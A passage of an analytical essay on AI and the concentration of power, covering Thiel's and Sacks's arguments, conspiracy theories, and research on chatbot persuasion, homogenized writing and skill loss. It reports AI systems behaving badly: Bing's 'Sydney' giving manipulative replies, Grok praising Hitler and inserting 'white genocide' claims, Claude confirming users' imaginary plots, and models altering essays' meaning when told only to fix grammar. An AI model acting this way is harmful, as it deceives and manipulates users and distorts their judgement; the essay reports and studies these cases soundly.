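Forethought would also make the first arrangement temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years, so that people could design a permanent system with help from advanced AI. Its model is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which began under interim agreements in 1964 and moved to permanent ones in 1973. The American member held a majority of the votes at first and lost it under the permanent agreement. But controlling Intelsat did not give the Americans control of the world, so they had much less to lose by honouring the agreement.

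The same doubt applies to a coalition's promises to countries outside it. Forethought wants the coalition to share the benefits of AI with these countries and credibly assure them that it will respect their sovereignty. Otherwise, they might steal the coalition's AI, neglect safety to catch up, or bomb its data centres. Like the poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, they could not rely on the coalition's promises without some power to enforce them. They would have reason to demand lasting leverage, such as control over part of the chip supply, before the coalition became too strong to resist.

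### The "New World Order" conspiracy theory

Fear of a world government also has an uglier history in the "New World Order" conspiracy theory that a hidden elite has worked for generations to bring every country under its rule. An early version dates from 1797, when the French priest Augustin Barruel blamed the French Revolution on a plot by Freemasons and the Illuminati, a Bavarian secret society that the authorities had already suppressed.

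Later versions of the theory accused Jews. In 1903 a Russian newspaper printed *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery presented as a record of Jewish leaders planning to rule the world. *The Times* of London showed in 1921 that the forger had copied much of it from an 1864 French political satire that did not mention a Jewish plot. The Nazis still used the forgery as propaganda. President George H. W. Bush used the phrase "new world order" in 1990 to mean cooperation between states after the cold war. In 1991 the American preacher Pat Robertson made the phrase the title of a bestselling book that drew on antisemitic writers. People who repeat the theory today often blame "globalists" or "international bankers", sometimes as code for Jews.

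Most real supporters of world government have worked in public. H. G. Wells published *The New World Order* under his own name in 1940, and Baruch read his plan aloud to the United Nations. Their proposals could still be bad. Early in his career, for example, Wells imagined a world state led by Britain and America that would "civilise" everyone else.

In Forethought's account, a project might end up ruling the world, even without a secret plan, because its AI improved faster than anyone else's. That account would be wrong if AI progress turned out to be slow or stayed evenly spread. Believers in a conspiracy theory about world government, by contrast, can treat missing evidence as proof that the plotters hide well. Small groups do sometimes plot to seize power, and AI may help them, but investigators can look for traces of a particular plot, such as a hidden loyalty in a model or an order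 that bypassed the usual checks.

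## The argument that fear of catastrophe leads to tyranny

A world government could arise without a plot if enough frightened people asked for one. Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, has argued since 2023 that fear of AI and other new dangers could bring about a worldwide tyranny. He has never set out the whole argument in one place, so anyone assessing it has to piece it together from his lectures and interviews, some of which he meant to keep private.

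Thiel gave an early version of this argument in January 2023 at the Oxford Union, a student debating society. According to WORLD's *A remarkable word of warning*, a sympathetic account of the speech, he worried less about technological progress than about the lack of it. He complained that little had advanced except computing, and that fear of climate change and AI had become an excuse for stagnation. He told his audience to fear the apocalypse less and the Antichrist more.

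In Conversations with Tyler's *Political Theology*, an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen in February 2024, Thiel said that any list of existential risks (dangers that could destroy humanity or its future) should include a totalitarian world government. That October he explained to Peter Robinson of the Hoover Institution how such a government might arise. Without the theology, his argument is:

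1. Constant talk of existential risks makes people want safety above everything else.
2. Only an authority with power over the whole world could provide that safety, because a technology banned in one country can be developed in another.
3. An authority that powerful would be totalitarian.
4. Its rule would be worse than the dangers it was meant to prevent.

Thiel thinks AI makes the second and third premises especially clear. He told Robinson that the authorities would have to monitor every keystroke everywhere to stop anyone from programming a dangerous system. He told Cowen that fears about AI deserve to be taken seriously. But he worries more about the people trying to stop AI, because any force strong enough to stop it is probably strong enough to destroy the world.

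He also thinks that slowing technology could lead to tyranny by stopping economic growth. Without growth, people can only gain at one another's expense, and he expects politics to become nastier and more autocratic.

By the time Thiel lectured in Rome in March 2026, his emphasis had changed. In *Peter Thiel in Rome*, the Jesuit writer Antonio Spadaro (2026) reports that Thiel now described the greatest risk as an "unjust peace", a stable order for which people give up their freedom. Thiel thought this more likely than not, gave a just peace a smaller chance and considered a global war unlikely. Predicting an unjust peace is a much weaker claim than predicting a totalitarian world government. The cold war division of Europe was arguably an unjust peace, since it left Poland and Hungary under Soviet control, and it ended without producing a world state.

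### The Antichrist and the restrainer

In the New Testament, the word "antichrist" appears only in the letters of John, where it means a deceiver who denies Christ. Later Christians combined it with other passages, including Paul's description of a "man of lawlessness", and came to expect a tyrant who would win the world's devotion shortly before the end of history. Thiel uses "Armageddon", the site of the last battle in the Book of Revelation, as shorthand for any catastrophe that destroys humanity. He says the Antichrist could be a person, a recurring type of person or a system, such as communism. The argument can also be read without the theology, with the Antichrist as a world dictator who seems kind.

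Thiel's favourite portrait of such a dictator comes from a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov. Solovyov's Antichrist is a brilliant humanitarian who writes a bestseller on universal peace and prosperity and sincerely thinks he is finishing Christ's work. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the Antichrist wins over most of the world's Christians by offering each church what it has always wanted. Then an elder of the Orthodox church asks what he believes about Christ, and he cannot answer.

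Thiel thinks the story has a plot hole, because Solovyov never properly explains why everyone submits. The story does offer some explanation, since its Europe has recently thrown off fifty years of foreign occupation and has good reason to want peace. But Thiel argues that nobody in 1900 could imagine weapons that might end humanity, and that after Hiroshima a dictator could come to power by constantly talking about Armageddon and offering to prevent it. Thiel compares this to *One World or None*, a short film that American atomic scientists supported in 1946.

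Thiel calls "peace and safety" the Antichrist's slogan. The phrase comes from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, which warns that sudden destruction will come while people are saying it. Most readers take this as a warning against complacency, which would apply better to people who dismiss talk of danger than to people who raise the alarm. But the political argument doesn't depend on the verse.

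The *katechon* is Paul's Greek word for whatever holds back the lawless man. A theologian writing for USC Dornsife notes that Paul never says what it is. The German legal theorist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi party in 1933, later applied the word to political powers that hold off chaos. According to Farrow's *Corrupting the Katechon*, the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver introduced Thiel to Schmitt's ideas decades ago.

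Thiel's main example of a katechon, or restrainer, is anti-communism between 1949 and 1989, which he describes as violent and hard to justify morally but effective against a communist world state. He warns that a restrainer can turn into the thing it restrains. He says that once the United States had stopped the communists from running the world, it was tempted to run the world itself. He considers it the natural candidate for both roles. He told Cowen that he wouldn't put too much weight on the idea.

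Thiel could have made the argument in secular terms, but he has given two reasons for using the Bible. In a San Francisco lecture in September 2025, which Hot Air's *Peter Thiel's Take on the Antichrist Is Interesting* (2025) quotes from a *Washington Post* report, he said there were many rational objections to a world state, such as high taxes, but that without the Bible "you will never find it scary enough". He gave Robinson a better reason, which is that "one world or none" makes a world government sound like the only way to survive, while "Antichrist or Armageddon" makes both options sound terrible, so people will look for a third.

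Press reports have sometimes muddled what Thiel said and where he said it. Lichtenberg presents *The Pope and the Antichrist*, a July 2026 essay by Thiel and Sam Wolfe in First Things, as a portrait of a ruler who uses AI and climate change to justify worldwide regulation. But the essay is about Pope Benedict XVI and his quarrel with the liberal theologian Hans Küng. Thiel and Wolfe think Benedict believed he was living in the end times. They mention AI once, in a list of dangers that young people fear.

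Peter Thiel attacked AI safety researchers in his San Francisco lectures. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* reports that he called Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky (a writer who wants to halt advanced AI development) and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist". He meant that they argue for a world government that would stop science, not that they intend evil.

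### What frightened people ask for

Good evidence supports the first premise, at least within countries. Less than seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance. Only one senator voted against it. Thiel raised this example after Cowen suggested that the world was more likely to break up into disorder than to unite, since it was hard to imagine China taking over India or any single power ruling the Middle East. Thiel said he too would have expected chaos after 2001. Instead there was less terrorism than people feared and far more monitoring of people and money.

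Some of that monitoring crosses borders. In San Francisco, Thiel described tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions as parts of an "Antichrist-like system", and said that American citizens can hardly escape their country's taxes wherever they go. In a 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, he said that drug regulators around the world tend to defer to the American one. These are his best examples, because they show how rules can spread over much of the world without a world government. But they are a long way from tyranny. Swiss voters, for example, can still change their government, even though they lost much of their banking secrecy under American pressure.

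Frightened countries often guard their independence more closely. Fear of atomic war after 1945 produced the Baruch Plan, but the great powers rejected one another's terms. When Covid spread in 2020, governments closed their borders and competed for masks and vaccines. The pandemic agreement that members of the World Health Organization adopted in May 2025 expressly denies the organisation any power to order lockdowns or vaccinations, and the United States still left the organisation. Fear seems to make people accept more power for their own governments, but there is little sign that it makes them accept a world government.

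Fear of tyranny can have the same effect as fear of catastrophe. Reason quotes Thiel recalling that under anti-communism "you could do some pretty bad stuff because the communists were so much worse". General Augusto Pinochet seized power in Chile in 1973, claiming to save the country from Marxism, and ruled as a dictator until 1990. If people will accept a strongman who promises to prevent Armageddon, they may also accept one who promises to stop the Antichrist. Thiel partly concedes this when he says that a restrainer can become what it restrains.

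### Treaties without a world state

The second premise is the weakest as a general claim. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, replied to the Oxford speech in *There’s no libertarian approach to preventing the end of the world* (2023), pointing to arms control treaties and sensible regulation as ways to reduce the danger.

The record of such treaties is mixed but much better than the premise implies. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000. By July 2023, inspectors had confirmed that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. None of this required a world state, and the agency that runs the chemical inspections employs only about 500 people.

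Treaties also fail. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop them. The ban had no inspectors, which made this easier. Syria used chemical weapons after joining the convention against them. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026. These failures are consistent with Bostrom's argument that some technologies would need something stronger than treaties.

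Whether AI is more like uranium or like an idea that anyone can copy depends largely on how many chips it needs. As long as the most capable systems need tens of thousands of scarce chips, inspectors can watch a few hundred large data centres without monitoring everyone's computer use. But developers keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips. Suppose a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today and the number falls by two-thirds each year. After five years it would need about 400, which would fit in an ordinary office building, and after ten years it would need about two. Inspecting large data centres might therefore give people several years to build defences, but it would not work forever. If nobody found a defence, Thiel's second premise would become more plausible each year.

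Thiel's third option leaves room for treaties. He told Cowen's audience that he would like a libertarian order of many nations, with people free to move between them and some international arrangements too weak to control them all. He told Robinson that countries should keep making trade treaties, but should send negotiators who don't believe in free trade and will fight over the details. An AI treaty negotiated by sceptics, with narrow powers and a right to withdraw, would seem to fit. Thiel and the researchers he criticises may therefore disagree less about the goal than his language suggests.

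### Power with no outside

Thiel supports the third premise partly by arguing that a world state would leave nobody outside to check it and nowhere to escape to. He compared it to East Germany with no West to flee to. This is a strong argument, and it doesn't depend on religion. Caplan reached a similar conclusion on secular grounds.

Robinson put to Thiel the view of Adrian Vermeule, a Harvard law professor, that a large government could be good if it followed Christian ethics and the principle of subsidiarity, which Leo XIV's encyclical also invokes. Thiel answered that if people treat nuclear weapons or the climate as absolute emergencies, the highest level of government will decide everything important about them, and the city of Palo Alto will have no say. He is right about the emergencies themselves, but a body with authority over warheads need not have any over schools or newspapers.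 The danger is that its authority will grow, especially if it can also watch everyone.

Part of the argument misreads Bostrom. Thiel told Cowen that Bostrom's essay was about stopping "all the AI risks", and that it suggested changing the culture so that nobody has heterodox ideas. Bostrom was writing about dangerous technologies in general, and he doubted that changing people's motives would do much good. *Peter Thiel’s speech at Oxford Debating Union on technological stagnation*, an introduction to the Oxford speech, says that Thiel grossly misquoted the same paper there. Thiel's argument is stronger when he says that policing able to stop every dangerous inventor could also stop every dissident.

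The premise therefore holds only in a narrower form. A world authority that could watch everyone, and that nobody could resist, would be easy to turn into a totalitarian government whatever its founders intended. But it might remain only authoritarian, and the premise would not apply to an inspectorate with no army. High taxes, which Thiel often mentions, are a poor sign of tyranny, since Danes pay some of the highest in the world and can vote out the government that sets them.

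Thiel defends the fourth premise mostly by arguing that people neglect the danger. He told Robinson that respectable people talk about Armageddon all the time, but anyone who mentions the Antichrist sounds as if they come from another planet. He concludes that we should worry far more about the Antichrist because nobody else does. This might be a good reason to give the subject more attention, but people neglect some dangers because they are small, so neglect does not show that a world tyranny would be worse than extinction, or more likely.

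He also argues that the bargain wouldn't work. In the biblical accounts, he says, the Antichrist comes before Armageddon. A world state might fail to control AI and leave people with both tyranny and catastrophe. If he is right, nobody should accept the bargain, but he offers no evidence that a government able to monitor every keystroke couldn't stop an AI project. It would be hard for him to explain why a state with total power over its people couldn't control its machines, unless the state was secretly building dangerous AI itself.

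The claim about stagnation is also doubtful. Japan's economy has grown very slowly since the early 1990s, and Japan is still a democracy. Germany in the early 1930s supports Thiel better, but its economy had collapsed rather than stagnated, with about six million people out of work.

The argument depends heavily on how powerful AI becomes. Thiel told Douthat that he thought AI was roughly as important as the internet was in the late 1990s. If he is right, drastic controls would prevent little harm, but AI would also be of little use to a world tyrant. More powerful AI would increase both dangers, so anyone who thinks AI could watch all of humanity cannot also dismiss what it might do without controls. Thiel may have underestimated AI. In February 2024 he repeated a forecast that it would solve all the problems in the US Mathematical Olympiad within three to five years. By July 2025 AI systems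 had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### David Sacks and *1984*

David Sacks makes a similar argument without referring to the Bible. In an October 2025 podcast interview, he said he prefers *1984* to *The Terminator* as a guide to the dangers of AI because he fears AI that lies to its users and rewrites history to benefit whoever is in power. The main character of *1984* works in a ministry that alters old newspapers to match the government's latest claims. This takes many clerks, and a surviving copy of the original can expose the lie. A chatbot could falsify history separately in each conversation, and there would be no original to check its account against.

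Sacks thinks safety regulation could bring this about, because it would give officials power over the systems that people increasingly rely on for information. He cited as an example a 2024 Colorado law meant to stop AI from discriminating in decisions such as hiring, and argued that developers could comply only by building political views into their models. In 2026 he also warned against a central AI under government control.

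China's censorship of chatbots shows that governments can do what he fears, but China's rules explicitly govern what a model may say. Requiring a company to protect its models from theft, or to test whether they can help someone make a virus, gives officials no obvious control over what the models tell people about history.

The two kinds of rule can overlap in practice. In September 2025 the head of the American broadcasting regulator publicly threatened the network ABC over a comedian's remarks, and ABC took his programme off the air for several days. The regulator's power over broadcasting licences was never intended for disputes about comedy. An agency that could block any AI model it considered unsafe could apply the same sort of pressure. Sacks therefore has a good argument against giving officials broad discretion, but a much weaker one against narrow rules that a company can challenge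 in court.

Sacks's strongest warning is about a central government AI, and Davidson and colleagues share the fear behind it. Such a system could combine tax, health and police records that separate agencies now hold.

But people who want to loosen safety rules can create this danger as easily as people who want to tighten them. In March 2025 President Trump, whom Sacks advises, ordered federal agencies to share their unclassified data with one another more freely. In July he ordered them to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The July order applies only to the government's own purchases, but it requires officials to decide what counts as neutral.

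Private owners of AI systems can also misrepresent the facts, without any government involvement. In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed because the change was clumsy, but a subtler one might have gone unnoticed.

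### Companies, Palantir and the speaker's interests

Both men say much less about companies than about governments, which is the largest gap in their arguments. Thiel fears a world state because nobody could check it or leave it. The same would be true of a company that controlled the only superintelligence, and leaving that company unregulated would remove the body most likely to notice it had gained such control. Thiel recognises part of this problem. He told Cowen that the huge advantages of scale in AI made him a little uncomfortable, and that a future in which nothing mattered except the next language model would be too centralised. He proposes developing many other technologies as well, which might help but would not stop one company from pulling ahead in AI.

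Patheos' *Peter Thiel’s Political & Theological Vision* (2026) quotes an essay by Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan priest who has advised the Vatican on technology, that calls Thiel a heretic against the "liberal consensus". Benanti points out that Thiel tells entrepreneurs to escape competition by building monopolies. Benanti thinks this leads to a world in which companies run essential services and democratic politics is a relic. Thiel's advice to businesses is also in tension with his wish for many competing nations. A monopoly in online payments is much less dangerous than one in superintelligence, but people who welcome the first may not notice when they have reached the second.

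Other parts of Benanti's case are less fair. According to Diakonos' *Christian or Heretic?*, a summary by the journalist Sandro Magister, Benanti says Thiel believes that only a despotic world government can save humanity. Thiel told Cowen and Robinson the opposite. Benanti also argues that institutions that use Palantir's software implicitly accept that society cannot govern itself, but a hospital does not accept this by buying the software to schedule operations.

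The most awkward fact for Thiel is his role at Palantir. He is its chairman, according to Bove (2026), in *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome*, and it sells software that lets armies, police forces and intelligence agencies search and combine their data. Douthat suggested to him that an Antichrist might find its products useful. Thiel said he obviously didn't think he was helping to bring one about. Palantir says its customers control their own data and that its software records who views which data. Those records could expose an officer who misused the data, but they would be of little use against a government that had decided to spy on everyone.

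Spadaro sees a contradiction in Thiel's remedies, which are faster technology, less regulation and more rivalry between states. He thinks they would make the tyranny Thiel fears more likely, and that a divided and competitive world is an ideal market for companies that sell surveillance. But he accepts that technology could become an instrument of total control and that an appeal to peace can hide injustice.

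Lichtenberg likewise observes that the people Thiel accuses of helping the Antichrist are the ones who might regulate his investments. This is a reason to check Thiel's claims, particularly those that listeners have to take on trust, such as his account of Bostrom, but it does not make the argument wrong. Many people who own no shares in Palantir have also said that a world state would leave people nowhere to flee. Sacks, a venture capitalist, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of spreading fear to obtain regulations that would suit it. That charge has the same limits, since AI might be dangerous even if Anthropic profited from a safety law.

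## How dependence on AI could wear away independent judgement

Sacks fears that history could be falsified, but somebody would have to order that. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their own culture even if nobody tried to take it from them.

### Why culture has served people

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, to cover beliefs, habits, values, art and media, which compete to spread. Recipes, money and ways of settling quarrels spread largely because they helped the people who adopted them. Harmful ideas could also spread by playing on fear or vanity, but if an idea ruined its believers, there were eventually too few of them left to spread it. Even a harmless idea needs people to pass it on. The Shakers, an American sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the 1840s and have only a handful now.

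An ideology that machines write, recommend and repeat would not need healthy human followers, so it could do more damage before it died out. Kulveit and colleagues give a mild early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and gave moody, manipulative replies. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models would then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

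People would have good reasons to let machines into their culture. Few people know anyone with unlimited patience and affection, and an AI companion can offer something like both. AI can also write songs and stories cheaply for a single person. As more conversation and entertainment came through AI, anyone who avoided it would miss more.

In the milder outcome, human culture would flourish but have little influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but who are marginal in the countries where they live. In the worst outcome, AI systems would make culture mostly for one another. That is hard to imagine while companies still earn money by pleasing human customers, so the cultural argument depends partly on the economic one. Kulveit and colleagues also concede that culture shapes what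 people want, so it is hard to tell when culture has stopped serving them.

The historian Jill Lepore puts more of the blame on particular people. Her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, published in August 2026, is about how companies and governments use digital systems to automate public debate and come to control it, according to Harvard FAS's *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of 'the artificial state'*. She begins in the late 1950s, when political campaigns started using computerised data on voters. Campaigns now send different messages to different groups of voters, while voters ask chatbots questions they might once have asked a neighbour or a local official. Lepore has called this the "factory farming of public life", as quoted in Tech Times UK's *AI Could Leave Humans With Less Control* (2026).

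Lepore, like Arendt, worries about people becoming superfluous. But she thinks a handful of billionaires are steering this process and that citizens have gone along with it, for example by posting about politics instead of voting. She calls the idea that the process is inevitable a "bogus premise" and thinks people can still reverse it. Her argument is historical, so it can't show how much a chatbot changes a voter's mind.

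### How much chatbots change people's minds

In the largest set of experiments on this question, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people about 8 points more than a control group, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved them almost 11 points more. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

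The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. With extra training, a small open-weight model became about as persuasive as one of OpenAI's much larger models, so the ability to build persuasive AI is not limited to the companies with the most chips.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran similar experiments around real elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and found larger effects than television-style advertisements usually have. In the American experiment, a conversation of about six minutes moved people nearly four points out of 100 towards the candidate they liked less, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. But when Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared a chatbot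 directly with campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds, the chatbot was no more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month, which is still a lot for one short conversation. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a study of 14,779 people by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, found that AI persuaded some participants to sign real petitions and give money to charity, but that its effect on attitudes did not predict its effect on behaviour.

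People in these experiments had agreed to talk about politics with a chatbot meant to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary life. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

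| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Increase in feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The hidden version had few opportunities to argue, raising basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. Even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics, 40% of its users never encountered the subject. Those who did hear the arguments changed their views only slightly. They usually got a sentence or two in passing, which is much weaker than a full debate.

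The comparison slightly overstates the open conversation's advantage, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. If it faded at the rate Hackenburg and colleagues found, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain after a month, still four times the hidden effect. The participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which may have made them more wary.

Persuasion can improve people's judgement as well as distort it. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues gave people an AI assistant that suggested better ways to phrase their messages in political arguments. Their opponents found the conversations better, and neither side changed its position.

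### Who owns the adviser

A chatbot's owner can change its political answers for everyone at once. Outside countries that censor chatbots by law, the best-documented case is Grok, which xAI altered several times in 2025. In February, users discovered an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and blamed an employee. In May, after Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, the company began to publish Grok's instructions.

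xAI kept changing Grok's instructions after it began publishing them. In July 2025 it told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them, and within days Grok was praising Hitler. The company apologised and withdrew the instruction. That month Grok also named misinformation as part of the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk publicly called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next version named low birth rates. *The New York Times* put a set of political questions to successive versions and reported in September that Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of them and to the left on about a third.

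Outsiders noticed these changes because they were crude, public or both. The experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closest to testing what an owner could do more discreetly, and it suggests that hidden instructions achieve little. Users of the biased version were also more likely to find it biased and less willing to recommend it. But a company could go further by training a slant into the model instead of adding an instruction, or by shading its answers on hundreds of subjects. It could also wait for people to ask about a subject. In late September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, a share that could grow.

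Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could regularly ask each chatbot the same questions and look for shifts in the answers. This would have caught most of what happened to Grok. It would be less useful against a model slanted from the start, because the auditors would see no change and would have to decide for themselves what a fair answer was.

Distrust of a chatbot offers some protection against being persuaded by it. DiGiuseppe and Robison found in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* that a chatbot was worse at talking people out of economic misconceptions if they thought it was politically biased. But the chatbot was arguing for the consensus among economists, so distrust can also protect false beliefs. A politician who disliked an accurate chatbot could reduce its influence just by calling it partisan.

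### Whether people write and think more alike

Even if the owners of AI models are honest, opinions might become less varied if millions of people take advice from the same few models. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) asked people to write essays with the help of a language model. The essays became more alike when people used a version trained on human feedback, but not when they used a version without that training. The sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before, so the similarity came from the text the model contributed.

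*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants and found that working with AI made people's ideas much less diverse as a set, by 0.86 standard deviations, though each person may still be better off. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human ideas for new products that students might buy for under $50. The AI's ideas were seven times as likely to rank in the top tenth, but they resembled one another more. Newer models produced more varied ideas, and asking them to adopt different personas or constraints brought the variety almost up to the human level. Most users will have no reason to prompt AI this way, since the loss of variety shows up only across the whole group.

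Sameness matters more if AI changes people's conclusions. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them a chatbot. Those who let it write much of the essay were nearly 70% more likely to end up neutral on the question. That group had only 27 people, and because they chose to use the chatbot this way, they may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

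A second test by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids that problem. They gave models from three companies 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. Even when told to correct only the grammar, the models changed the essays' meaning and pushed them in a common direction. One student had written that "perhaps America is not ready" for such cars. The corrected version dropped the "perhaps" and added a hope of one day enjoying their advantages. A writer in a hurry might accept these changes without noticing them.

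Claims about whole cultures have held up less well. In 2025 Liwei Jiang and colleagues warned of an "Artificial Hivemind", because models from different companies gave such similar answers to open-ended requests. They reported that metaphors about time fell into just two groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 750 new metaphors from 15 models. About 80% mentioned a river, but the rest included pickpockets, glaciers and calligraphers. Nobody had asked a comparable group of people, who might also have said "river". Schaeffer and colleagues still found some excess similarity and don't claim to have settled the question.

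Studies of real websites have a different weakness. Researchers often use software to turn each text into a list of numbers, then measure how similar the lists are. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found that with some software the similarity score mostly reflects how long the texts are. One of the two researchers had earlier reported that conservatives on Reddit began to sound more alike after ChatGPT appeared, while liberals changed much less. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of the same length, 81% of that difference remained. The same test reproduced all of an apparent convergence in 575,000 answers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

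There is better evidence about style. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an analysis of 880,000 texts in which AI made the writing more uniform but left the core content unchanged. This does not show that AI makes people's opinions more uniform.

### Skill and effort

People could also keep their own opinions but get worse at forming them. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the second, which fixed a flaw in the first, some participants had an AI assistant for 11 fraction problems, then lost it without warning for three more. They solved 71% of the last three, against 77% for people who had worked alone throughout. The third experiment, on reading comprehension, also found harm.

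The damage was concentrated among the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. The groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand, but people chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the difference.

Giving up early may matter more for judgement than getting fractions wrong, because thinking for oneself takes patience. In the first experiment, AI users skipped 20% of the final problems, while the other participants skipped 11%. In the second, the rates were 10% and 7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some participants may have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the assistant.

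These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and there is little evidence over longer periods. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that Polish doctors who had become used to AI help during colonoscopies found precancerous growths in about 22% of patients when working without it, compared with 28% before the AI was introduced. The study was not randomised, so other changes in the clinics could have contributed. Many other studies rely on surveys. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) points out that one of these, which followed office workers over time, measured perceived rather than actual decline in their skills.

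Calculators are an encouraging precedent. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which using calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. But a pupil with a calculator still has to work out which calculation to do, whereas a chatbot can do the whole problem. Chatbots can also teach. Liu, Christian and colleagues describe a school experiment in which ordinary access to GPT-4 during maths practice made pupils worse at working alone, but a version designed as a tutor avoided part of the harm.

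### Conversations in which people hand over their judgement

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of lost judgement in real use, using AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It counted a conversation as potentially disempowering if it could leave the user with false beliefs, value judgements that weren't really the user's own, or actions at odds with the user's values. Losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars, did not count by itself, since a person who relies on satellite navigation still decides where to go.

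Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. With a hundred million conversations a day, that would still mean 76,000 cases daily. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those about software.

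Some users asked Claude whether a partner was abusive and accepted its judgement. Others had it write their romantic messages word for word. A few came back to say they regretted sending them, saying things like "it wasn't me". Claude also told some people that imaginary plots against them were real, and most of those who acted on such beliefs showed no regret.

Users gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to others, which is the best evidence so far for the kind of selection that Kulveit and colleagues describe. If companies train chatbots on what pleases people at the time, a chatbot that gives verdicts may do better than one that asks users what they think. But in a small test with invented conversations, Anthropic's own training signal neither encouraged nor discouraged such answers.

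Moderate and severe cases became more common among user-rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, since the people giving ratings may have changed. They also saw each conversation in isolation and usually couldn't tell what the user did next. They didn't set out to count the benefits, such as the power a tenant would gain if she couldn't afford a lawyer but learned from Claude that her landlord was breaking the law.

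### Print, television and whole cultures

Fears about new media are very old. Plato has Socrates complain that writing will weaken people's memories, and in 1492 the German abbot Johannes Trithemius defended copying by hand against the printing press. Both men were partly right about what people would lose, but few people today would give up reading to regain it.

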